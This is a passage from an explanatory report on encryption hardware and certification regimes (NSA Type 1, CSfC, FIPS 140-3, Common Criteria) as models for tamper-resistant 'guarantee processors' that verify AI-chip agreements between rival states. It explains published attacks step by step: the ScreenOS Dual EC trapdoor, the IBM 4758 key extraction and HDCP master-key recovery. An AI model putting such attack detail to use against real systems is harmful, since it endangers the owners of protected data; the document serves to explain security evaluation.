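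| PCIe IDE | PCIe ports of the processor and the attached device | Available in recent server processors; extent of use unclear |
| Ultra Ethernet security | Network card | Manufacturers are adding it to new cards |
| UALinkSec | Accelerator | First compliant circuit design on offer since March 2026 |
| NVLink encryption | GPU, and any switch that has to read the data | Built into the Vera Rubin NVL72; extent of use unclear |

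The circuit design for UALinkSec comes from Synopsys, which licenses such designs to chip manufacturers. A manufacturer still has to build it into an accelerator before anyone can use it.

End-to-end encryption also conflicts with a common way to speed up training, in which switches add up results from several accelerators as the data passes through. Switches cannot do this with ciphertext. Petrie and Aarne propose giving these switches their own guarantee processors and keys. The switches then become part of the trusted equipment again, and a verifier has to protect them as carefully as the accelerators.

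Customers may not use the encryption even when the hardware offers it. In a survey that VentureBeat cites, 18 per cent of organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57 per cent were testing it. An industry group that promotes the technology co-published the survey, so these shares may be somewhat high.

### Fewer exposed wires, fewer independent checks

The cable between an accelerator and a separate encryptor carries plaintext. A military base can guard that cable, but an AI operator who wants to break a rule could tap it or connect it to something else. If the accelerator encrypts data itself, only ciphertext leaves the chip. Petrie and Aarne add that signals are much harder to alter when they stay within a chip. Putting the guarantee processor on the same chip also prevents anyone from diverting accelerators from the factory before the processor is attached.

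The drawback of building encryption into an accelerator is that everyone has to trust the accelerator's manufacturer. A verifier could buy a separate encryptor from another company, take samples apart and compare them with the published design. But an accelerator's encryption block is a tiny part of a very complex chip, and the chip's manufacturer also controls the firmware. Examining the block closely enough to rule out a hidden weakness would probably destroy the chip, and the result would strictly apply only to that sample.

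The usual substitute for inspection is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. This check can reveal that an operator has changed the software, but a dishonest manufacturer could issue certificates for chips with a hidden weakness. In the survey on confidential computing, 84 per cent of respondents reported problems with validating attestation.

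Separate boxes also let two parties protect the same data without trusting each other's equipment. If two rival states both need to keep the traffic between two sites secret from outsiders, each could supply a pair of encryptors, and the traffic would pass through both pairs. An outsider would have to defeat both pairs to read the data, although a malicious device could still leak a little through the timing or size of its messages. With encryption built into the accelerator, both states have to accept a single company's design.

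Building encryption into the chip also makes repairs harder. An operator can replace a faulty separate encryptor without touching the computers behind it, and General Dynamics sells its fastest modules as user-replaceable parts. If an accelerator's encryption block has a flaw that new firmware cannot fix, the operator has to replace the accelerator or accept the flaw.

Petrie and Aarne propose a compromise for chips with built-in guarantees. The manufacturer would put the guarantee processor in its own block and publish that block's design, while keeping the rest of the accelerator secret. Auditors could then study the design, but they would still need evidence that the factory had built it as published. They would also have to check that no other part of the chip could read the keys or route data around the block.

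The network card is a compromise between a separate box and a block in the accelerator. It contains fast encryption hardware, but a company other than the accelerator's maker can produce it, and an operator can replace it. Petrie and Aarne consider a modified card a promising way to add an interlock to existing accelerators. However, the large cloud companies already have their own cards and encryption protocols, which would be costly to replace.

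Two or three 800 Gb/s cards, or four or five of General Dynamics' fastest modules, could encrypt a Rubin accelerator's connection to the data centre network, which gives a verifier some choice of supplier for that link. But NVLink traffic does not pass through a network card, so the verifier would have to rely on encryption in NVIDIA's own chips for NVLink connections.

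## How does the NSA approve equipment for classified links?

The NSA approves equipment for classified links in two ways. It certifies encryptors, usually called Type 1 products, that manufacturers develop under its supervision. It also lets agencies combine two layers of commercial encryption, on the theory that an attacker is unlikely to break both. A rival state would have little reason to trust a Type 1 product, because only the US government sees the full evaluation. Two commercial layers might be more convincing, but only if they don't fail for the same reason.

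### Type 1 products

The US government's official glossary used to define four numbered types of cryptographic product, with Type 1 for classified information. The glossary has since dropped the numbers, and procurement officials no longer use them. Manufacturers still do, for example in General Dynamics' *TACLANE Network Encryption*.

The NSA certifies equipment developed specifically for government use or control and does not accept direct requests from commercial vendors, according to its *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024). The manufacturer follows NSA procedures from the design stage onward and uses algorithms that the NSA has approved, some of them secret. Evaluators then test and formally analyse the device's cryptography, its other functions, its resistance to tampering and any emissions that could leak information. They also examine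 how the company makes and delivers the device, since someone could alter it on the way to the customer.

The restrictions continue after the sale. A Type 1 encryptor without its keys is generally unclassified but still a controlled item, so its holders must account for every unit and report any that go missing. The NSA's approval covers the device only when it holds the proper keys, which come from a government-run system.

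Outsiders can usually learn that a device passed and the highest classification it may protect, but not which tests it underwent or what flaws the evaluators found. The NSA keeps these details secret because a list of weaknesses would help attackers, so a Type 1 product meets Anderson's requirement of verifiability only for the NSA and the few people it gives access.

### A link with two layers

The alternative is a programme called Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC). NSA policy makes it the first option to consider, although the NSA states that CSfC "has not replaced Type 1". The agency publishes design packages for mobile devices, wireless networks on a site, links between sites, and stored data. Customers choose products from an approved list. To get on the list, a product needs FIPS and Common Criteria certificates, and its manufacturer must agree to fix flaws promptly.

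Suppose that two offices, each with a secret network, want to connect over the public internet. Each office installs an inner encryptor from one manufacturer and an outer encryptor from another. A packet then travels as follows:

1. A computer in the first office sends the packet, in plaintext, to the inner encryptor.
2. The inner encryptor encrypts it and addresses the result to the inner encryptor in the other office.
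3. The outer encryptor encrypts that result again, using different keys, and addresses it to the other outer encryptor.
4. The packet crosses a firewall, the internet and a second firewall. The other office's encryptors then remove the two layers in reverse order.

Engineers call the network between the inner and outer encryptors gray because its data is encrypted once. The red side carries plaintext, and the black side carries data encrypted twice. Dunker and Green's *CSfC Overview* says that both layers can use IPsec, or one can use MACsec. Several secret networks at different levels can share an outer layer, and the design keeps them from communicating with each other.

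An attacker who breaks the outer layer finds only the inner encryptor's ciphertext. If the inner encryptor is faulty and sends out plaintext, the outer one still encrypts it. Using two layers makes the link somewhat less efficient and less reliable. At 54 bytes per layer, a typical figure for IPsec, the two layers take up about 7 per cent of a 1,500-byte packet. The link works only when all four encryptors do. If each is out of service 0.1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the link is down for about 35 hours a year, compared with 9 for a single device.

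Each customer must register its installation before using it, following the process in the NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook*. The official who accepts the risk on the customer's behalf confirms that a compliance checklist is accurate, signs a registration form and submits both with network diagrams. A review board considers any departures from the published design. The NSA then acknowledges the registration, typically for one year. To renew it, the customer must meet the latest version of the design. A senior NSA official accepts the risk in the design, while the customer's official is responsible for building and running the link as specified.

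### Does 1 in 100 become 1 in 10,000?

Suppose that an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking each layer in a given year. If the layers fail independently, the chance of breaking both is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

That would be a very large gain from buying a second commercial product. But the second factor should be the chance of breaking one layer given that the other is already broken, and anything the layers share raises that chance. The table keeps each layer's total risk at 1 in 100 and varies how much of that risk comes from causes that break both layers at once.

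| Share of each layer's risk from common causes | Chance that both layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 900 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

With a common share of just 10 per cent, the second layer reduces the risk by a factor of about 9 instead of 100.

Shared code is one such cause. The NSA originally required the two layers to come from different manufacturers. It now also accepts two products from the same manufacturer if the company can show that their code is significantly different. The company must document what the products share in cryptographic hardware, operating systems, software libraries and development teams, and show that the supply chain is no riskier than with two suppliers. This exception seems to test independence more directly than the original rule, which requires no such comparison between products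 from different manufacturers, even though both may use the same open-source library. In 2014 a bug in one such library, OpenSSL, exposed products from many manufacturers.

The same staff may also run both layers. The NSA notes that security products fail more often through errors in implementation or configuration than through weak algorithms. An administrator who misunderstands the design can make the same mistake in both layers, and a malicious one with access to both encryptors can disable them.

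Finally, both layers have to use algorithms from the same NSA list. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. If both layers of a link depend on an affected algorithm, both are weaker, even if they come from different manufacturers.

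An attacker doesn't have to break both layers at the same time. The NSA (2026) warned in October that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. If a weakness in the outer layer reveals old keys, an eavesdropper can remove that layer from the recordings and wait for a weakness in the inner one. Repairing the outer encryptor would protect new traffic but not the recordings.

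There seems to be no public measurement of how often the two layers fail together. The NSA's risk assessment is classified, and only customers with the right clearance can request it. Without such evidence, 1 in 10,000 is better treated as a best case than as an estimate.

### Time, cost and trust

Official figures for comparing the two routes are scarce, particularly on cost. The NSA mentions only "potential cost savings" from competition between suppliers. But it sees a strong business case for CSfC as a replacement for protected distribution systems, which physically protect the cable.

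| | Type 1 product | CSfC |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approval | No official figure, but usually years | Up to 180 days to evaluate a product; months to field a link |
| Equipment | One specialised encryptor at each end | Two commercial encryptors at each end, often with firewalls |
| Speed | 100 Gb/s confirmed; 400 Gb/s unclear | That of the slower of the two approved products |
| Handling | Controlled devices and government keys | Supply-chain checks on each product, software updates and regular re-registration |
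| Who must be trusted | The NSA and one manufacturer | The NSA, test laboratories, usually two manufacturers, and the customer's administrators |

The 180 days cover only the evaluation of a finished product, while the time for a Type 1 device includes much of its development. The difference is therefore smaller than it looks, but it still matters for links whose speed doubles every few years. General Dynamics says its certified encryptors run at up to 800 Gb/s, which matches two of its 400 Gb/s modules in one chassis, but this does not show whether those modules have their own certificates.

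### The quantum deadlines

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key methods that most encryptors use to agree on keys and check signatures. The NSA still considers AES with 256-bit keys safe, so the encryption of the data itself can stay the same. To replace the public-key methods, the agency has chosen a set of algorithms called CNSA 2.0, mainly ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

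The table combines dates from the NSA with dates that atsec's *CNSA compliance to be mandatory starting in 2027* gives for National Information Assurance Partnership product evaluations. Every CSfC product needs one of these evaluations.

| Date | What changes for national security systems |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New acquisitions must comply with CNSA 2.0 |
| 1 January 2028 | Evaluators stop accepting products that do not fully comply |
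| 1 January 2029 | Evaluators stop adding such products to their public list |
| 31 December 2030 | Agencies must have phased out equipment that cannot support the new algorithms |
| 31 December 2031 | Systems must use the new algorithms |

Stern (2026), who leads the NSA's work on quantum resistance, describes the agency's dates as defaults because some product lines may have their own. High-grade equipment such as Type 1 encryptors follows separate modernisation rules. But the Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy* applies the 2030 and 2031 deadlines to all of the department's systems unless it makes an exception. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order this year moved the general federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

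Some encryptors already in use will need only new software, if they have enough memory and processing power. An ML-KEM public key of the required strength takes up 1,568 bytes, compared with about 100 for the elliptic-curve key it replaces. The ML-KEM key is too large for the unencrypted messages that start an IPsec key exchange, so the NSA expects encryptors to agree on a first key by an old method and then send the ML-KEM key over a connection encrypted with that first key.

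Firmware is a harder problem because the method a device uses to check the manufacturer's signature before installing an update is often fixed for the life of the device. If an attacker learned to forge that signature, the device would accept malicious firmware, and the owner might be unable to correct this with another update. On 2 December the NSA (2026) told owners and vendors to speed up the transition immediately, partly because of the AI companies' discoveries, and to plan for replacing hardware where necessary.

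The transition also gives the two layers of a CSfC link more in common. Until now, one layer could use RSA and the other elliptic curves. That made no difference against a quantum computer, which would break both, but it offered some protection against an advance on only one of them. CNSA 2.0 has only ML-KEM for agreeing on keys. At the end of November, Anthropic published research that slightly weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though Otto reports that it does not amount to a practical break. (The joint statement describes the weaknesses it reported as unrelated to this research.)

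Designers could combine ML-KEM with an older method, so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA does not require this for security, because added complexity can introduce errors. That argument is reasonable for a single device but weaker for a two-layer system, which is meant to survive the failure of one layer. The IPsec procedure described above does combine two methods, but because of the message size. Designers could also load the same secret key into both ends of one layer in advance, as operators did with the KG-84, so that this layer does not need public-key methods to agree on keys. The NSA already allows this in some CSfC designs.

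Guarantee processors for AI chips would face the same problem with firmware. Their certificates would also be vulnerable, because if someone broke the signature method in 2032, an operator could forge a complete set for 2028. A verifier should therefore collect certificates as the chips produce them and keep its own dated copies.

### What rival states could use

Type 1 approval would probably not persuade a rival state that a device is secure. The NSA intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so the rival would suspect it of approving a device with a weakness that only the NSA knew about. Two rival states could instead each have their own experts evaluate the same device in secret, and use it only if both states were satisfied. But experts who found a flaw might keep quiet about it, because their government could use it against the other side.

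CSfC's layers would suit rival states better, since each state could supply one layer at both ends of the link. The NSA does not allow this even with allies, because the United States must own and operate every component of a CSfC link that carries data to foreign partners. The agency is exploring letting each country run its own end, but each would then have to trust the other's equipment with the data they share. Rival states could also use different national algorithms, such as China's standard cipher, SM4, which would make the layers more independent than CSfC's.

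On an AI link, the order of the layers would matter. If the operator's encryptor were on the inside and the verifier's device on the outside, the verifier's device would receive only ciphertext, so it could not leak the operator's secrets. It could still count bytes and restrict which groups of accelerators communicate. But enforcing a rule about what the chips are computing would require both parties' devices to read the data. Using two devices would still make the rule harder to evade, since a forbidden transfer would have to get past both, but either device could leak secrets. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 50.

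An AI agreement could also copy CSfC's registration of each site, with diagrams of its links and yearly renewal. But CSfC relies on the customer's official to confirm that the installation follows the design, which is reasonable when the customer wants to protect its own secrets. The corresponding official at an AI data centre would work for the party under suspicion, so the verifier would have to inspect the links itself.

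## What do FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria certificates prove?

A FIPS 140-3 or Common Criteria certificate proves that a laboratory checked one version of a product against written requirements and that a government body accepted the results. FIPS 140-3 covers cryptography, while Common Criteria can cover any security product, including a data diode with no cryptography. Both schemes publish much more than the NSA does about Type 1 encryptors, so a buyer can find out what the laboratory examined. Attackers have still found ways into certified products, through flaws the laboratory missed and software it didn't have to examine.

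### The module boundary and the four levels

To get a FIPS 140-3 certificate, a manufacturer first defines the boundary of the "cryptographic module", which can be a complete encryptor, a single chip or a software library. The requirements apply to everything inside the boundary and to the ports and commands through which data crosses it. A program outside the boundary can misuse the module without affecting the certificate.

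Most of the requirements in FIPS 140-3 come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. Geomys, the company that submits the Go programming language's cryptographic module for certification, calls FIPS 140-3 "basically an empty pointer" to that standard in its newsletter *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026).

Laboratories rate each module in several areas, such as physical security, user authentication and self-tests, and the lowest rating determines the overall level. The physical demands rise as follows:

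| Level | Physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts; none for software |
| 2 | An opaque casing with seals or coatings that show tampering, or with pick-resistant locks |
| 3 | A strong casing; opening a cover or door erases the keys; extreme temperatures and voltages must not expose them |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys; active protection against extreme temperatures and voltages |

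Petrie and Aarne's tamper-evident enclosure resembles FIPS 140-3 Level 2, and their tamper-responsive one resembles Level 4. But Level 4 requires only that the module erase its keys, and a binding limit would also need a way to disable the chip.

### From the laboratory to the certificate

The manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory, and the process then has four main steps:

1. The laboratory gives each algorithm test inputs and compares the outputs with the correct answers. NIST issues a certificate for the algorithms that pass.
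2. If the module has its own source of randomness, NIST evaluates that source separately.
3. The laboratory tests the whole module and sends a report to a validation programme that NIST runs jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.
4. Government reviewers send comments, and the laboratory answers them, if necessary with further tests. Once they agree, NIST publishes the certificate.

The first step is the easiest to interpret, because AES has only one correct output for a given key and input. But a device can encrypt correctly with keys that an attacker can guess. NIST has long warned that algorithm certificates alone do not make a product compliant. Even the finished certificate may not establish that the keys are hard to guess. NIST's *Certificate #5247*, for the Go module, gives "no assurance of the minimum strength" of the keys the module generates.

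Government review used to take years. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reports that only 19 modules had completed FIPS 140-3 review by 2024, two years after the reviews began. NIST temporarily issued interim certificates, which required a less rigorous review and were valid for two years instead of the usual five. In a talk for the testing company Lightship, Lawlor (2025) estimated that the programme had about 15 people for 236 modules and reported a target of clearing the queue by mid-2026.

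The programme has come close to that target. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 contains 181 modules and names 172 of them. Only 13 of the named modules were waiting for a reviewer. Nine had been waiting for less than five weeks, and the other four, all storage drives from SK hynix companies, had been waiting since 2025.

The complete review still takes much longer than the wait for a reviewer. The first version of the Go module spent at least 11 months on the list before it received its certificate in April 2026. Its successor joined the list that month and was still in the comment stage in mid-November, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. In *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, Archer (2026) expected a SafeLogic module to be validated by the end of this year. It was also in the comment stage six months after submission. These times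 do not include the laboratory's work. NIST (2026) acknowledged in April that innovation was outpacing the capacity of manufacturers, laboratories and reviewers, and is trying to automate more of the process.

### Security targets, assurance levels and protection profiles

A Common Criteria evaluation starts from the manufacturer's security target, a document that sets out threats and assumptions. The target for the Tenix data diode lists four threats: someone on the high network might send secrets through the device, someone might tamper with it, data from the low network might change how it works, and a hardware fault might open a path back. The target also assumes that the site guards the device, prevents eavesdropping on its emanations and has no other connection between the two networks. The laboratory checks whether the product counters the threats if the assumptions hold, but the buyer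 must check whether they hold at a particular site.

The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, measures how thoroughly evaluators examined the evidence. At EAL1 they mainly test whether the product behaves as described. At EAL4 they also study its design and source code, and at EAL7 they need formal models and proofs. A high level does not mean that a product does more, since the EAL7 diodes have only one security claim each, while a firewall at EAL4 may have dozens.

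Under the American scheme at the time, commercial laboratories evaluated products up to EAL4. The Tenix diode had to meet stricter requirements, and NSA staff did much of the additional analysis, according to the National Information Assurance Partnership. When the manufacturer later made the diode faster, the NSA examined only the evidence that the change affected, and the security target stayed the same.

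If manufacturers write their own targets, two firewalls with the same assurance level may have passed quite different evaluations. The United States now relies instead on protection profiles, which set common requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls, and the tests that every laboratory must run. This makes evaluations faster and easier to compare. But the profiles for network equipment do not generally require laboratories to study source code, so laboratories are less likely to find a subtle flaw in it. Germany's BSI and some other European bodies still certify products at the high assurance levels.

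There does not seem to be a protection profile for an AI interlock, and existing profiles would be a poor basis for one. The common profile for network devices assumes that the owner protects the device physically and that its administrators are trustworthy. An interlock under an international agreement would have to treat the owner and administrators as possible attackers.

### How certificates age

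A FIPS 140-3 certificate normally stays active for five years, but a rule change can end it sooner. NIST's *Certificate #3041* (2017) covers the Thales Datacryptor, an Ethernet encryptor for 1 and 10 Gb/s links. The device reached Level 3 under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST has since changed its rules on how devices agree on keys, so it now lists the certificate as historical.

The same hardware had a separate certificate for use with a licence that connects several sites. NIST moved that certificate to historical status when it retired a group of older random number generators. According to NIST, this version's key exchange also had a strength of only 80 bits, which is too weak today. Neither certificate's change in status was due to a newly found flaw in the Datacryptor, and its AES encryption is still an approved method. An owner therefore can't tell from the word "historical"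 alone whether a device is dangerous or just hasn't been tested under the current rules.

US agencies should not buy products with historical certificates, but NIST lets them decide whether to accept the risk of keeping products they already have. This now affects many products, because all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates became historical after 21 September 2026 under the schedule in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. The number of active certificates fell from more than 1,000 in April to 771 in late November, which is consistent with that change.

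Certificates also conflict with rapid patching, because each one covers specific versions. NIST treats unvalidated cryptography as if it gave no protection, so a manufacturer's fix for a serious flaw may leave a link officially unprotected. Fixes for publicly known flaws can go through a shorter review, but a laboratory still has to assess the change. CISA gave agencies about a day to update their Cisco firewalls, far less than even the shorter review takes.

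Go programmers face a milder form of this choice. They can use either the certified first version of the module or the second, which is still under review. The second version adds safety improvements and a quantum-resistant signature method, and it had already been available for about two months when the first received its certificate.

### ScreenOS: a flaw inside the boundary

Juniper's ScreenOS firewalls show what a laboratory can miss. ScreenOS also encrypted connections between sites, and needed random numbers to choose the keys. From 2008, a generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had designed, supplied starting values to an older generator called X9.31, and the firewall was supposed to use only the output of X9.31.

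This precaution mattered because Dual EC can contain a trapdoor. It uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number *s*. At each step it outputs most of one coordinate of the point *s*Q, and takes its next secret number from the point *s*P. Suppose that an eavesdropper knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. The eavesdropper sees 30 of the coordinate's 32 bytes, tries the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the other two, and calculates

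*d* × (*s*Q) = *s* × (*d*Q) = *s*P.

This gives the next secret number, and with it all later output, including the keys.

*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs the code from the firmware and finds that X9.31 never ran in the default configuration. The Dual EC code and the X9.31 loop shared a counter. The Dual EC code left the counter at 32, so the loop exited before running X9.31, and the firewall used raw Dual EC output. The firewall also sends a random value unencrypted at the start of each connection. The same release lengthened this value from 20 bytes to 32, which is more than the 26 bytes an attacker needs.

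Juniper's own engineers apparently made these changes. In 2012 an intruder replaced Q in Juniper's source code with a different point, presumably one for which the intruder knew *d*. The intruder also changed the expected answer in the generator's self-test, so the firewall still passed. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* lists releases 6.2.0r15 to r18 and 6.3.0r12 to r20 as affected. A second change, in 2013, added a hidden administrator password. Juniper discovered both in a code review and disclosed them in December 2015.

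ScreenOS had a FIPS certificate that named X9.31 as its generator. That generator was inside the boundary, and the laboratory failed to notice that the device never used it. Tests of the individual algorithms could not have revealed this, since each generator could pass when tested separately. It is less clear whether any laboratory examined a release with the intruder's Q. If one did, testing the output would not have revealed the change, because the output looks equally random with the intruder's point or the original.

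The laboratory's mistake was serious but understandable, because several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in this routine also overlooked it at first. Checkoway and colleagues recommend writing cryptographic code so that a reviewer can understand each part in isolation, and testing that every safeguard runs. Another team found a separate problem with X9.31. Some old firewalls used it with a key written into the software, which let eavesdroppers decrypt traffic. Threatpost's *DUHK Attack Exposes Gaps in FIPS Certification* reports that the team also blamed the certification process.

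### The IBM 4758: an attack outside the boundary

The IBM 4758 was a secure coprocessor, a small computer in a tamper-responsive casing that banks used to protect the keys for cash machines. In 1998 it became the first device to reach the highest level of FIPS 140-1, an earlier version of the standard. The certificate covered the hardware and the basic software that loaded and checked other programs, but not the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the IBM software through which a bank's computers sent the device commands to create, use and export keys.

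In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, of the University of Cambridge, extracted keys through the CCA without opening the casing. The attacker needed about 20 minutes of access to the device and permission to combine parts of keys. The attack went roughly as follows:

1. The attacker used the CCA to create thousands of keys that were only as strong as single DES, an old cipher with 56-bit keys, and had the device encrypt the same test value under each.
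2. A circuit board costing about 1,000 dollars tried possible keys and compared each result with all the test values at once. With 16,384 keys to find instead of one, it needed about two days to find a match.
3. The CCA did not tie the two halves of a strong key together, so the attacker could assemble an apparently strong key from weak halves already found.
4. The attacker asked the device to export the bank's keys, encrypted under that known key.

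Each command worked as IBM had designed it, and the weakness came from combining them. IBM later corrected the CCA. The physical certificate was still correct, because nobody had broken the casing. But a bank that relied on "Level 4" to keep its keys safe was relying on software that the Level 4 evaluation had left out.

### Certifying a guarantee processor

Like the 4758, a guarantee processor would run replaceable software on certified hardware, and its evaluators could divide the work similarly.

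| Part | When to evaluate it | What would require a new evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure, start-up code, signature checks, encryption circuits, source of randomness | Once for each hardware design | New attacks or new cryptographic rules |
| Software that reads the accelerator's commands and runs the rules | Once for each accelerator model | A changed command format or any correction |
| The rule | Every version | Any change |
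| The installation | At every site | Repairs, moves and new connections |

The division saves work only if an update to the rule cannot affect the other parts. The NSA could examine just the changed parts of the Tenix diode because the diode is a simple circuit with no software. In ScreenOS, turning one local variable into a shared one disabled a safeguard elsewhere in the program. To prevent this, the designers could write rules in a restricted language that gives them no access to the keys and lets them send out only a fixed-format report. Evaluators would check those restrictions once. For each new rule, they would check whether it correctly expresses what the states have agreed, and whether an operator could defeat it with a sequence of individually permitted commands, as with the CCA.

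Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if enough members of a predetermined group of stakeholders approve it. An update could change who has to approve later updates, so evaluators should treat that as more serious than a new rule. Once a fix is installed, the processor should block a return to the older version, even if that version's certificate is still valid.

If every fix needed six months of review, operators could exploit a known flaw in the meantime. The fixed part of the processor could accept an emergency update without a full evaluation if the update only adds restrictions to the current rule. However, a hostile state could abuse this to stop its rival's chips, so such updates would still need both sides' approval and should expire after a short time. Fixes to the software that enforces the restrictions would still need a full evaluation.

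Existing institutions would not be neutral evaluators between rival states. The Canadian body that helps run the FIPS programme is part of Canada's signals intelligence agency, and the NSA helped set up the American Common Criteria scheme. About 30 countries recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, normally only up to EAL2 or under shared protection profiles, but China and Russia are not among them.

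Rival states may find it easier to agree on the requirements than on a laboratory. China has national standards based on ISO/IEC 19790 and the Common Criteria. Each state's laboratory could sign the exact version of the code it had examined, and the processor would run only versions with both signatures. Publishing the code would make it riskier for a laboratory to keep quiet about a flaw, since researchers elsewhere could find it too, as they did with the unused random number generator in ScreenOS.

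## What happened to HDCP, the link encryption built into video equipment?

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts the signal between a video source, such as a disc player, and a screen. It is meant to let the owner of both devices watch a film but not record the digital signal, whereas an ordinary encryptor protects its owner's data from outsiders. Nearly every modern television contains HDCP. Someone published its master key in 2010, ten years after Intel released the first version.

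### How a player recognises a screen

Intel's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000) specified the first version of HDCP for DVI, a cable for computer monitors. Later versions also cover HDMI, the usual television cable. A film on a disc or a streaming service has its own encryption, which the player must remove before it can show the picture. Without HDCP, anyone could record a perfect copy from the cable.

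Each device contains a public list of zeros and ones, called its selection vector, and a set of private numbers. Before the player sends a protected film, the two devices go through a handshake:

1. The player sends the screen its selection vector and a random number.
2. The screen replies with its own selection vector. The player checks that this vector is not on a list of revoked ones.
3. Each device calculates a key from its own private numbers and the other's vector. If both sets of numbers are genuine, the two keys are identical.
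4. The screen combines the key with the random number and returns a short result, which the player compares with its own.
5. If the results match, the player encrypts the video with the key and sends it.

Manufacturers cannot generate valid private keys themselves, so they buy them under licence from Digital Content Protection (DCP), an Intel subsidiary. DCP's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) requires a manufacturer to pay $15,000 a year, plus another $15,000 for a million sets of keys (1.5 cents per device). The manufacturer must also keep the keys secret and follow rules about what its products may do with protected video.

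Digital Content Protection (DCP) enforces these rules mainly through the contract. It can buy products in shops and examine them. A manufacturer that seriously breaks the rules owes between $1 million and $8 million, and film studios can ask a court to stop sales. DCP's *A Note about Licensing and Compliance* warns that a product can pass the compliance tests and still break the rules, a limitation shared by the certificates for encryptors.

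The technical remedy is revocation. DCP adds a device's selection vector to a list that studios distribute with new films, and players then will not send those films to that device. DCP may do this if someone has copied or leaked the device's keys, or if a court or government body such as the NSA requires it. It may not revoke a whole model just because the manufacturer designed it badly. The manufacturer normally gets 15 business days' notice and can demand arbitration. These limits presumably protect customers, whose screens would otherwise go blank because of someone else's mistake.

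### A secret table and a few additions

The private numbers come from a secret table, the master key. The real table has 40 rows and 40 columns, but a table of three by three works the same way:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The table is symmetric, so the number in row 1, column 2 is the same as the number in row 2, column 1. To make keys for a device, DCP adds up the rows that the device's selection vector marks with a 1:

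| Device | Selection vector | Rows added | Private numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 1 and 2 | 7, 8, 8 |
| B | 0, 1, 1 | 2 and 3 | 6, 10, 11 |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 8, 15, 12 |

Suppose player A connects to screen B. B's vector has ones in the second and third positions, so A adds its second and third private numbers and gets 8 + 8 = 16. A's vector has ones in the first and second positions, so B adds its first and second private numbers and gets 6 + 10 = 16. Both devices now have the key 16, although neither has sent a private number over the cable. A's sum covers the entries in rows 1 and 2 of columns 2 and 3, and B's covers those in rows 2 and 3 of columns 1 and 2. These are the same numbers because the table is symmetric.

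Suppose someone extracts the private numbers from all three devices. Subtracting A's numbers from C's leaves row 3 (1, 7, 4), and subtracting B's from C's leaves row 1 (2, 5, 1). Subtracting row 1 from A's numbers leaves row 2 (5, 3, 7). The attacker now has the whole table and can make keys for a device that DCP never approved. For example, a device with the vector 1, 0, 1 would get the private numbers 3, 12, 5, and if it connected to A, both would calculate the key 15.

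The three devices have to be independent, meaning that none of their vectors is a combination of the other two. An attacker would learn nothing new from a fourth device.

Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues (2001) described this attack on the real scheme in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*. In the real scheme, each vector has 20 ones and 20 zeros, each private number has 56 bits, and devices keep only the last 56 bits of a sum. With the keys of 40 suitable devices, a desktop computer can recover the master key in a few seconds. Intel's specification did not explain how DCP generated the keys, but Crosby and colleagues proved that any method that makes the two sums agree is equivalent to a table like this one, so it has the same weakness.

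Finding suitable devices is easy, because they send their public vectors to anything that connects to them. An attacker can therefore check whether a collection is sufficient before extracting any private numbers. In simulations, 40 random devices were enough 29.5 per cent of the time, 42 devices 77 per cent and 50 devices 99.9 per cent. The attacker could also buy keys. In 2001 a licensee could get 10,000 sets for 16,000 dollars, which was more than enough to work out DCP's master key.

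The cryptographer Rolf Blom had published a method very similar to HDCP's in the 1980s, and had recognised that users who pooled their keys could break it. The more numbers each device stores, the more devices are needed to break the method. A threshold of 40 devices might be adequate for a small group of trusted users, but not for a product on sale to the public.

Intel's designers chose the method to save money. They told Crosby and colleagues that HDCP had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic building blocks of a chip. Crosby and colleagues estimated that standard cryptography would have needed fewer than 30,000, though they had not checked whether the cipher they suggested was fast enough for uncompressed video.

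### From a paper to a published key

The industry kept using HDCP. In 2005 the European electronics industry required it for televisions with the "HD ready" label. In 2006 Edward Felten of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy wrote in *HDCP Could Have Been Better* that news of the flaw did not seem to have changed Hollywood's plans at all.

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which restricts tools for getting round copy protection, also discouraged further research. According to Crosby and colleagues, the cryptographer Niels Ferguson had found weaknesses in HDCP but withheld them because of the Act. Crosby said in a statement accompanying the 2001 paper that he did not expect to analyse any more such schemes unless the Act changed.

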